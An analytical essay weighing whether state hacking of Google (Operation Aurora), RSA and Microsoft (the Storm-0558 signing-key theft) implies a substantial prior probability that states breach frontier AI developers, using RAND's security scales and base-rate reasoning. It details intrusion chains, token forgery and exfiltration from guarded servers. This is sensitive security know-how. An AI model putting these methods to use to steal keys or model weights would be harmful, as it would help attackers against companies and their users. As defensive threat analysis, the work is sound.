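# What state breaches of leading technology firms imply for the security of frontier AI developers

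## The argument and the concepts it uses

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of such a company's value lies in its model weights, which are large files containing the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Researchers and governments therefore want to know how well these companies could withstand a state actor, meaning a hacking group that works for a government or that investigators judge to act on its behalf. There is little direct public evidence on this, so writers often reason from breaches of other companies. State actors have broken into some of the best-resourced technology firms in the world, including Google in 2009 and Microsoft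 several times since 2020.

### The argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning goes like this:

1. State actors have breached well-funded technology firms that had experienced security teams.
2. Frontier AI developers have no better defences than those firms had.
3. States want what frontier AI developers hold.
4. So, before anyone looks at evidence about a particular developer, the probability that a state actor will breach it should be substantial.

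The past breaches show that money and skill do not reliably keep states out, but they do not by themselves show how often states get in. The opening premise would be true if there had been one breach among three firms in a single year, or one among thirty firms over fifteen years, yet the yearly rate per firm is 150 times higher in the first case. "Substantial" is also vague without a number and a time period.

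The core of the argument appears in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation that draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. For Microsoft, the report's footnote cites the theft of source code in 2022 by Lapsus$, a criminal group. The case still supports the argument, since a state could presumably do what criminals did, but a count of state breaches would have to include Microsoft on the basis of other intrusions.

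The essay Situational Awareness, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, observed that state actors regularly hack Microsoft and concluded that AI companies could secure their most important secrets only with government help. That claim is much stronger than the one above, which gives a starting probability and leaves open what better defences could achieve.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more reserved in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They wrote that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They noted that Microsoft's email systems had been infiltrated, but also that no theft of model weights had been confirmed as of December 2025. They also counted Microsoft among the "leading AI companies", so the breached firms and the AI developers overlap. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, also belongs to both groups.

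There is little public evidence about the developers' own defences, and most of it is second-hand. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Financial Times story, says security reviews placed both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below level three. By either account, both companies fall short of the level RAND designed to withstand ordinary state operations.

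State interest is easier to show. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The method is distillation, in which a company sends another firm's model huge numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation requires no break-in, so the accusation is evidence of demand for these models but little evidence of breaches. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, described a more familiar kind of espionage, in which a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that AI companies have responded by hiring from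 US intelligence agencies.

### Base rate, reference class and prior

The argument's conclusion is a particular kind of probability, which an example can explain. Suppose a woman moves into a block of flats and wonders how likely it is that someone will steal her bicycle from the courtyard in the coming year. The neighbours tell her that thieves took 4 of the 40 bicycles kept there last year. The *base rate*, meaning how often the event has happened in a group of comparable cases, is therefore 10 percent a year. That group, here the bicycles in the courtyard, is the *reference class*. If she takes 10 percent as her own probability before she considers anything particular to her bicycle, that figure is her *prior*. She can then adjust it upward because her bicycle is expensive and downward because she owns a good lock.

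Choosing the reference class is harder than the arithmetic. She might have got 2 percent if she had asked about all bicycles in the city, including those kept indoors, or 25 percent if she had asked only about expensive bicycles in courtyards. Each figure is correct for its own group, so she has to decide which group's bicycles are most like hers. The chance of theft also depends on the period. At 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, if the years are independent of each other.

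Applied to AI developers, the argument replaces bicycles with companies and thefts with breaches. The comparison fails in one important respect, because the owner of a stolen bicycle knows that it is gone, whereas a company still has its files after a spy copies them and may never find out about the breach.

### Login tokens, signing keys and multifactor authentication

Several of the best-known breaches depend on how people log in to online services. When an employee signs in to her company email, a login server checks her password. If the password is right, the server gives her browser a *token*, a short piece of data that records who she is, which services she may use and when the permission expires. The browser sends the token with every request, so she doesn't have to retype her password for each message.

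The email server must distinguish real tokens from forged ones, so the login server attaches a digital signature to each token. It computes the signature from the token's contents and a secret number called the *signing key*. Other servers can check the signature with a matching public number, but nobody can use that number to produce new signatures. If someone alters a token, for instance by replacing one user's name with another's, the signature no longer matches the token's contents and the email server rejects it.

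*Multifactor authentication* requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key that the employee plugs into her computer. It stops most thieves who have only her password, but not one who copies her token after she signs in, because the token already records that she passed the checks. That thief can act as her until the token expires or the company cancels it.

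Theft of the signing key is far worse. With the key, an intruder can create valid tokens for any account at any service that accepts the key's signatures. He needs no password or second proof of identity because he never signs in. The email server cannot distinguish a forged token from a real one. RAND therefore distinguishes compromising existing credentials, such as one person's password, from undermining the access control system itself, though both attacks end with an intruder in somebody's account.

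### Four levels of depth of access

News reports use "breach" for anything from one infected laptop to the loss of a company's most valuable secret. To keep such events apart, every case below gets one of four levels according to how far the intruder got:

1. **Foothold.** The intruder can run programs on a company machine or log in to a company account, but there is no evidence that he read anything of importance.
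2. **Internal communications.** The intruder read email, chat, support tickets or internal documents.
3. **Source code.** The intruder read, copied or was able to change the code of the company's products or internal systems.
4. **Critical secret.** The intruder obtained the asset that the firm protects most. At a cloud provider this may be a signing key; at an AI developer it is the model weights.

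Each case is placed at the deepest level that the public evidence supports. The levels rank the value of what the intruder reached, and an intruder need not pass through them in order. For example, someone can obtain a signing key without opening the source code. The placement also depends on how much the victim could reconstruct and chose to publish, so a case may be at the foothold level only because the public record is incomplete.

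### RAND's scales for attackers and defenders

Depth of access describes what happened in a breach, whereas RAND built two matching scales to relate an attacker's strength to the protection that model weights would need. Operational capacity (OC) grades a single operation by its people, time and money, and security level (SL) grades a system by the operations it could resist. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints both scales.

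| Level | Attacker (OC) | People and time | Budget, up to | Defender (SL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | Likely stops OC1 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | Likely stops most of OC2 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | 10 people, several months | $1 million | Likely stops OC3 |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading state groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Likely stops most of OC4 |
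| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most of OC5 |

The figures in the OC3 row don't fit insiders, because a disgruntled researcher has little money and no team but already has access. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. According to RAND, the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and the category covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5.

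How often states can mount such operations matters as much as their size. RAND states that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which could mean 100 for each nation or for all of them together. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, took it as a worldwide total. RAND also cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though many of these may have been smaller than OC4. Even if the RAND figure is a worldwide total, states could make several attempts a year on each of a handful of AI developers if they made them a priority.

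RAND's experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. As a hypothetical example, if each operation had a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent operations would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

The scales summarise expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they agreed least about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most here. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also doesn't give a probability for "likely". For forecasting purposes, Dean set the threshold at a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months.

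### A breach is not a theft of weights

The argument is about how likely a state actor is to get into a developer's network, and getting in does not mean the intruder will steal the weights. RAND expected the weights of frontier models to be terabytes in size and to keep growing, and files that large are slower to copy and easier to monitor than a mailbox. A developer can also keep the weights on a few guarded servers, which it cannot do with email. An intruder who reads a chief executive's messages for months has breached the company at the level of internal communications but may be no closer to the weights.

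Such an intruder may still steal what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They note that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Insights are spread across code, documents and conversations, and a few sentences can convey one, so a breach that reaches only email or source code can expose them. A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model at once, while one who takes a training method needs chips, data and engineers of his own to use it. However, he can keep using the method in every model he trains afterwards.

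## Operation Aurora and what Google changed afterwards

In December 2009 Google's security staff found intruders in the company's corporate network. The break-in was part of Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against more than twenty large companies, and the hackers were probably working for the Chinese state. Some people cite the case as evidence that states can breach even one of the richest and most technically skilled firms of the time. Others take it as a sign that a private company can keep states out, because Google then rebuilt its defences and no state intrusion of similar depth into its corporate network has become public since.

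### What Google confirmed

Nearly everything Google confirmed at the time is in *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, published on 12 January 2010. He wrote that a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" had come from China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, which he did not describe. He said they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals.

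Drummond wrote that one of the attackers' main goals was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they seemed to have failed. They reached two accounts and saw only subject lines and details such as the date the account was created. Google also found that outsiders were routinely reading the mail of dozens of other advocates for human rights in China. Those outsiders had most likely got in by tricking the users or infecting their computers rather than by breaching Google.

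Drummond traced the attack to China but did not accuse the Chinese government. Two days later, *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) noted that it was still unclear who was responsible. Twelve years later, Google did blame a state, calling the incident a "sophisticated nation-state attack" in *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*.

### How the intruders reached the login code

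Drummond did not explain how the attackers got in. Malicious Life's *Operation Aurora, Part 2*, a podcast episode, traces the entry to a *zero-day* in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix. A browser flaw like this can let a web page run the attacker's program on a visitor's computer.

Most of the remaining detail comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of Google's investigation, who spoke to the New York Times. Markoff (2010), in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, gave this sequence:

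1. The intruders sent an instant message containing a link to a Google employee in China.
2. The employee clicked on the link, and the page behind it gave them access to the employee's computer.
3. From there they got into the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California. They seemed to know the developers' names, which they may have found in Moma, an internal directory that describes each employee's work.
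4. They took control of the repository in which the developers kept their source code.
5. They copied the code of Gaia, the system through which users and employees sign in to almost all of Google's services, to machines at Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas. Where it went next is unknown.

Google has since confirmed a little of this. Android Authority reported that the company's documentary about its security teams starts the story on 14 December 2009, when an employee received a suspicious message.

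Someone with Gaia's code can study how the login server checks passwords and issues tokens, and can look for mistakes that Google's engineers missed, but signing a token also requires the signing key. Markoff's source said the intruders did not appear to have taken users' passwords. Experts Markoff consulted worried that the intruders had meant to plant a back door in Gaia, though the experts thought this would have been extremely hard, particularly once Google knew of the theft.

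Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora*, a short case summary, reports that McAfee, the security company that analysed the malware, believed source-code repositories were the main target across the victims. Drummond had instead stressed the targeting of activists. The two explanations are compatible, because a flaw found in Gaia's source code would have let the attackers into any activist's mailbox.

### The database of surveillance orders

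A more damaging loss came to light three years later. Nakashima (2013), in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, reported that the intruders had accessed Google's records of thousands of court orders allowing US investigators to monitor particular email accounts. Some were classified orders against suspected foreign spies, so China could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching. Nakashima's sources, unnamed current and former US officials, did not know how much the intruders had learned. Google and the FBI declined to comment.

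According to these officials, Google told the FBI about the database soon after finding the breach but did not tell the public. The company and the government then argued for months over whether the FBI could see Google's technical logs, and Google refused access to an agent who travelled to its headquarters. The FBI eventually concluded that the breach had not harmed national security.

The officials also said that the intruders had been inside for at least a year, whereas Markoff's source had described a raid of less than two days. Both could be right if the two days cover only the attack on Gaia, but the *dwell time*, the period between an intruder's first access and its detection, remains very uncertain. Nakashima's article also needs some care because it wrongly reports that Drummond announced the theft of the search engine's source code, when he had mentioned only intellectual property.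 A Microsoft official had said that the same kind of intruder searched his company for accounts under surveillance, but Microsoft denied that the campaign had compromised its servers, and the official withdrew the suggestion.

### The RSA theft and the interest in login systems

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest description of what these hackers wanted. The Board was a US government panel of officials and industry experts. Google told the Board that the group behind Aurora tried to find out where companies kept the source code for account logins and which engineers worked on it. The group also studied how companies deployed login systems and where they stored the keys that protect login cookies, the small files in which browsers keep tokens. This fits what Markoff's source said about the Gaia developers,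 but the two accounts may not be independent, because both seem to come from people familiar with Google's investigation.

In March 2011 intruders stole login secrets from RSA, a security company that sold small electronic fobs for multifactor authentication under the name SecurID. Each fob contained a secret number called a *seed*, from which it computed a six-digit code that changed about every minute. The customer's login server held the same seed, so it could check the code. A thief with the seed could compute the codes without the fob, but would still need the user's password and have to know which user the seed belonged to.

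WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, which draws on interviews with former RSA executives, reconstructs the theft. An employee in Australia opened a spreadsheet attached to an email about recruitment, and the file exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash. The intruders took usernames and passwords from one machine's memory to log in to the next, until they had administrators' accounts. RSA kept the seeds on a single guarded server, behind a firewall that let only one other machine connect. That machine fetched a batch of seeds every fifteen minutes. The intruders took it over and sent thousands of requests a second for nine hours. RSA's staff had begun hunting the intruders about five days after the first infection and were chasing them through the network during the theft. One analyst found the stolen file on a hacked Rackspace server and tried to delete it,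 but the thieves had moved it moments earlier.

A developer that keeps its weights on a few guarded servers would rely on much the same design, though its files would be far larger than a list of seeds.

RSA told Congress later that year that the attackers had extracted information related to SecurID. Several of its former executives told WIRED that nobody ever proved the thieves had a complete and readable set of seeds. But Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, maintains that it watched intruders enter valid SecurID codes on its own network. The director of the NSA also told a Senate committee that the theft had led to the hacking of at least one contractor. Lockheed's evidence is direct enough to classify the RSA breach as one that reached a critical secret.

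In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google's analysts then linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible for Aurora and the RSA theft. An entity could be one hacker or one contractor, so this doesn't show that a single team carried out all three operations. Elsewhere in its review, the Board attributes both earlier operations to Storm-0558 without this qualification. WIRED connects the RSA breach to APT1, a unit of the Chinese army. Both attributions could be partly right, because some RSA executives believed that two groups were in their network at once, one much more skilled than the other.

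If Google's link is correct, the three thefts are stronger evidence that one group kept pursuing login systems for fourteen years, but weaker evidence that many state groups can carry out such thefts.

### Google's rebuild

Manila Bulletin's *Hacking Google* (2022) reported that Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the company had completely overhauled its security after Aurora, with "billions of dollars of new investment" and thousands of experts. Her statement was publicity for the documentary, but the Cyber Safety Review Board gives specifics, again from Google's briefing.

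Google changed its login system to rely as much as possible on *stateful tokens*, each of which the login server records in a database under a unique identifier. When someone presents a token, Google can check the database as well as the signature. A forger who has stolen the signing key can produce a valid signature, but the check fails because his token isn't in the database. The method doesn't work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, so Google still needs some tokens that a server accepts on the signature alone. It made those tokens expire sooner.

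Google also automated the replacement of signing keys wherever it could. If a company changes its keys every month, a stolen key stops working within weeks. The key that Storm-0558 used against Microsoft in 2023 dated from 2016.

Google introduced hardware keys for employee logins, based on a standard called FIDO. If an employee types a SecurID code into a fake website, the site's operator can quickly use it on the real one. A FIDO key prevents this because its response works only for the genuine site's address. The key's secret also stays in the device, and the login server holds only a matching public key, so there is no central store of seeds to steal.

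Google also adopted *zero-trust* networks. Older corporate networks often give a computer access to internal systems just because it is inside the building or on the company's connection. A zero-trust network checks the user and the device before granting access to each system, wherever the computer is.

These measures would probably have made Aurora harder, but not impossible. A browser flaw could still give an intruder control of an employee's computer, and once she has signed in with her hardware key, the intruder can act through her session. Zero trust should then limit the intruder to the systems that she and her computer may use. That is a serious obstacle if she works in a sales office in Beijing, but a small one if she maintains the login code. The Board found that other large cloud providers had also redesigned their login systems in response to Aurora, and that they had controls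 Microsoft lacked in 2023. This is good evidence that better designs exist and that private firms can run them, but weaker evidence about how often those designs stop a state.

### Has Google kept states out since 2010?

The main evidence for Google's security is that no second Aurora has become public, though the company has been a very attractive target for nearly 17 years. Further evidence comes from 2014, when North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures over *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Major cinema chains refused to show the film, but Google sold it online, and no retaliatory breach of Google became public. North Korea would have had reason to publicize a success, so the lack of a known breach is stronger evidence here than it would be if the attacker were a spy agency, which would usually keep a success secret. Still, withstanding whatever North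 Korea may have tried that winter is much easier than withstanding everything China might try over many years.

Spies try to avoid detection, and a company that detects them may not disclose the breach. Google was unusually open about Aurora, but if Nakashima's sources are right, it did not disclose that the intruders had reached the database of surveillance orders, perhaps the most sensitive thing they accessed.

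How strongly the silence indicates good defences depends heavily on the share of breaches that become public. Suppose, hypothetically, that states breach a firm like Google in 20 percent of years. If every breach became public, the chance of hearing of none in 17 years would be 0.8¹⁷, or about 2 percent, so the silence would nearly rule out that rate. If only 30 percent became public, news of a breach would arrive in 6 percent of years, and the chance of 17 silent years would be 0.94¹⁷, or about 35 percent. With the same 30 percent becoming public, the chance would be about 90 percent for a much better defended firm, which states breach in only 2 percent of years. On these assumptions, the silence is about two and a half times as likely for the better defended firm, which is a modest reason to think better of Google's defences.

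States have also obtained Google's internal traffic without the company's knowledge. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a Washington Post article reprinted by the Tico Times, reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents describe MUSCULAR, a project in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied data from the fibre-optic cables linking Google's data centres and from those linking Yahoo's. Google encrypted traffic between its users and its servers but removed the encryption inside its network, where the data centres constantly copied accounts to one another. In one 30-day period ending in January 2013, the project sent about 181 million records from Google and Yahoo to NSA headquarters.

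The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, replied that the agency had no access to Google's servers. As Reason pointed out, this did not address the Post's report, which was about the tapping of cables between data centres. According to an interview on PBS, the documents also showed data in formats that exist only inside the companies' private networks, which is hard to explain unless someone was reading the internal traffic. Google said it was "not aware of this activity". It had announced a month earlier, more than three years after Aurora, that it was hurrying to encrypt the links, so it understood the weakness but did not know that anyone was exploiting it.

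The tapping differs from a break-in, because the documents do not show the agencies logging in to a Google computer. The two agencies also had physical access to cables that few other states could match, and encryption has since made this method much less useful. Even so, the tapping shows that for some time after 2010 Google did not hold off every state, although from the outside it would have looked as though it had.

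### Depth of access

Aurora belongs at the level of source code. Markoff's source described the theft of Gaia's code in detail, and McAfee's view of the campaign and the Cyber Safety Review Board's description of the group both support this placement. The surveillance-order database was highly sensitive, but the security of every Google account did not depend on it, and there is no public evidence that the intruders obtained the signing keys. What Google confirmed in January 2010 would, on its own, place the case one level lower, at internal communications, because "intellectual property" could mean documents as easily as code.

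## The stolen Microsoft signing key

The Aurora intruders are not publicly known to have obtained a signing key, but Storm-0558 obtained one of Microsoft's and used it in May and June 2023 to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft's own servers accepted signatures forged with the key, so the group certainly had it, but Microsoft has never found out how the group got it.

The fullest account is the report the Cyber Safety Review Board completed in March 2024 after consulting 20 organisations. The Board reached its judgements independently of Microsoft, but most of its detail about the company's internal systems came from Microsoft, which cooperated fully. The Board does not name its sources for many other facts.

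### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft runs two login systems. It designed the first, for personal accounts such as Hotmail addresses, more than 20 years ago. It later built a separate one, now called Entra, for businesses and governments. Each system has its own signing keys, and a token from one should not work in the other.

The stolen key belonged to the consumer system and dated from 2016. Microsoft had automated the replacement of old keys, known as *rotation*, in its business system, but engineers still rotated consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March, but put this off when work to strengthen the consumer system ran into difficulties. Staff received no alert that an old key was still active, so Microsoft's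 servers still accepted the key's signatures in 2023.

That alone would have exposed only consumer mail. Microsoft's blog post *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes a second mistake, which exposed business mail. In September 2018 the company began publishing the public numbers for both systems' keys in one place, so that developers could write applications that accept both kinds of account. A program that uses this shared list must check that the signature matches a key on the list and that the key belongs to the right system. Microsoft's code library made only the first check, but when the email service switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made both. From then on, a business mail server would accept a token in a government official's name even if a consumer key had signed it.

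According to the Board, the key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered this, and guesses that the group did so by trial and error. If the group stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key could not open business mail until Microsoft made a mistake the following year.

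### What the group read

Storm-0558 got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and a congressman, Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the department's compromised accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's imminent visit to Beijing.

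The small number of victims understates how serious the breach was, because the key could open almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft thinks the group limited its targets after weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The key could also have worked on other applications that accept Microsoft logins, though Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for email.

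### A customer raised the alarm

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of mailbox access, which staff had studied to learn which applications normally opened the department's mail. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

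The log came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later reproduced the group's method of extracting email and judged that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. The evidence was therefore available to any customer who paid for the log and examined it closely, but the Board heard that few organisations did.

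Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices. It invalidated the key on 24 June and recognised on 26 June that the tokens were forgeries. The Board gives both dates but does not explain why Microsoft invalidated the key before it recognised the forgeries. The group then tried to make new tokens, failed, and turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Its attempts to use the invalidated key helped the investigators, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used that key, so any new token signed with it had to be a forgery.

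Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, which means the intrusion went undetected for about a month. It may have gone undetected for longer, because Microsoft based the date on logs that companies typically keep for 30 days, and 15 May is close to 30 days before the alarm. If the key was stolen in 2021, the theft itself went unnoticed for much longer.

At a June 2024 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company now gave business customers the logs at no extra charge and that he wished it had moved faster. He also argued that a customer finding the intruders was "the way it should work", since no single organisation can see everything. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits. Smith had a point about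 email, because a customer knows best what its normal use looks like, but customers could have noticed only the use of the stolen key, not the theft itself.

### The engineer's laptop

Storm-0558 had been in Microsoft's corporate network before, between April and August 2021. A year earlier, Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop because of the engineer's expertise in 5G. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, which worked from the compromised laptop. The intruders captured a login token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. They then searched documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, for information about logins and how the company manages its cloud.

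The group may have taken the signing key during those months. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected, mainly because it knows of no other time when this group was in its network. That is weak evidence, because Microsoft missed the compromised laptop and the theft of the key. The group could have entered unnoticed at another time after Microsoft created the key in 2016. Its interest in login systems in 2021 doesn't show when it took the key, since it might have been looking for one or learning how to use one it already had. Microsoft also looked for a malicious insider and found no evidence of one.

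### Forty-six hypotheses and a mistaken explanation

After Microsoft realized that someone had the key, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key could have been obtained, ranging from an insider stealing it during its creation to an attacker breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. For each one, teams tried to prove how the theft could have occurred, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. The work was still going on nine months later.

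On 6 September 2023 Microsoft said its technical investigation was complete and published an explanation. When a program crashes, the system can save a copy of the program's memory, called a *crash dump*, for engineers to study. According to Microsoft, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021. A software error left the signing key in the dump, and Microsoft's scanning tools missed it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, where the engineer's account could reach it. Microsoft had not kept logs that would show the group copying the dump, but it called this "the most probable mechanism" by which the group got the key.

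In *Storm-0558 Update*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz praised Microsoft for its openness but thought its post raised as many questions as it answered.

The doubts were justified, because Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and admitted this to the Board in November, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The correction also changed the account of the software error, which would have affected whether a dump could leave the signing system, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had also described moving such dumps as standard practice, but explained in the correction that it meant only that no rule had prohibited this.

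Microsoft kept as its "leading hypothesis" a broader version of the theory, that the key left the secure environment through some operational error and the group then reached it in the debugging area through the engineer's account. But according to the Board, after Microsoft failed to find the dump, it no longer considered the crash-dump theory more probable than the others. Both statements can be true if the key got out in some other form, but there is no evidence that it did.

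Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the post were "not material". Smith said at the hearing that his staff had seen nothing in the changed theory that customers could act on, though he agreed that the company should have updated the post again. The Board's objection is stronger, because a customer who believes Microsoft has found and fixed the flaw will reasonably trust its cloud more than one who knows the company is still looking for it.

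No public evidence since then has settled the question. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security programme, still refers only to the attack methods "that we suspect the actor used". The July 2026 edition, *Securing our future* (2026), does not explain the theft, and Microsoft last updated its original post in March 2024. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys in the summer of 2023, which should have made any stolen copies useless for forging new tokens.

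### The Board's finding that the breach was preventable

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It said the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its consumer keys, by hand or automatically, or had set up an alert for old ones. Without the flaw in the email service, it said, the group could not have reached the State Department or any other business customer. It also found that Microsoft would probably have stopped or detected the group without a customer's help if it had looked for tokens that differed from those its own software produces.

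The Board supported its finding by comparing Microsoft with other cloud providers. Microsoft used *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them, and a single key could sign them for every consumer account. Amazon Web Services gives each customer a separate secret key for each user or role. The customer's software derives a narrower key from it to sign one request, such as an instruction to read a particular file, without sending the secret key. The signature authorises only that action, even if someone intercepts it. Oracle's cloud requires each customer organisation to have its own pair of keys and to sign every request, so a thief who stole one organisation's key could not use it to access another's account.

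These designs greatly reduce what an intruder gains from one stolen key. But the Board's descriptions come from briefings by the companies, which had a commercial interest in looking better than Microsoft, and the Board does not report testing the designs. AWS and Oracle also had a different problem to solve. A provider can reasonably require a business's software to hold a private key and sign each request, but it is much harder to require this of someone who reads personal email in a web browser. Google is a closer comparison because it also runs a consumer email service, and the database of issued tokens it introduced after Aurora is designed to catch this kind of forgery.

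At the hearing, Smith said it was probably a mistake to have people who work for a company's competitors on the Board that reviews it. Another member of the committee, Seth Magaziner, stated for the record that Microsoft's competitors had recused themselves from the findings and the final report. The Board's list of members who took part includes nobody from Google, Amazon or Oracle. Smith still accepted responsibility for every one of the Board's findings.

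### One firm's failings or the power of states

If the Board is right, the case may be better evidence about Microsoft than about what states can do. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, called the intrusion "not sophisticated" and said that basic precautions would have prevented it. Russian hackers got into Microsoft's corporate email only months later, which the Board took as a sign that the company still gave security too little priority. On this reading, a firm that replaces its keys and checks its tokens properly can learn little from the case about its own risk.

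The speed of Microsoft's repairs suggests that it could have fixed these weaknesses earlier with existing technology. By September 2024 it had moved its signing keys into *hardware security modules*, which are devices that protect keys from the rest of the system, and had automated their rotation. In November 2025 it reported that it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign business tokens to a more protected form of cloud computing. But the repairs were part of a programme that took the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and few companies could afford anything similar.

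Green's description is hard to accept in full. The FBI and CISA judged that the operation was the work of a highly sophisticated state group with particular knowledge of login systems. More importantly, nobody can say how difficult the theft was without knowing how the group did it. According to Microsoft, the key was supposed to stay in an isolated network, where staff needed background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware login devices, and could not use email or browse the web. The Board still judged that Microsoft had not protected the key well enough, but these were serious precautions, and the group obtained the key despite them.

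Most of the Board's remedies would have limited what the group could do with the key after stealing it. Rotation would have made the key expire, and a proper check would have confined it to consumer mail. An AI developer cannot limit the use of stolen model weights in this way, because a copy keeps working whatever the developer does afterwards. The theft therefore matters much more to AI developers than the forgery, and it is the part of the case that investigators understand least.

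The finding that the breach was preventable is also no reason to leave it out of a base rate. Investigators can find avoidable errors after most breaches, and a hacking group that spends years looking for errors will find some that the company has missed. Suppose states breach carelessly run firms in 20 percent of years and carefully run firms in 4 percent. Someone who thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind should start with a 12 percent yearly chance of a breach. She should move towards 20 percent if she learns that the developer has left old keys active for years, and towards 4 percent if she learns that it is careful. The Board's findings are most useful for this adjustment because they identify which lapses to look for.

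Smith told the committee that attackers had targeted resources on Microsoft's network more than 80 million times in the 18 months that included the Chinese and Russian breaches. His testimony did not separate state operations from other attacks, and mass phishing emails take almost no effort to send. Counting every attempt makes the success rate tiny, at two in 80 million, and would make any company look safe. The number of years in which a state breached a company is a better measure of the risk to an AI developer.

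### Depth of access

The 2023 breach belongs at the deepest level, "critical secret", because the group could not have signed the tokens without the key. This classification holds regardless of how the group stole the key.

The 2021 intrusion is harder to classify. On its own, it belongs at the level of internal communications, because the group read internal documents. Microsoft believes that the group also reached sensitive login data, but has not said publicly what data. If that data included the signing key, the two intrusions were one breach, which reached a critical secret in 2021 and was discovered two years later. Otherwise they were separate breaches, and the date of the more serious one is unknown.

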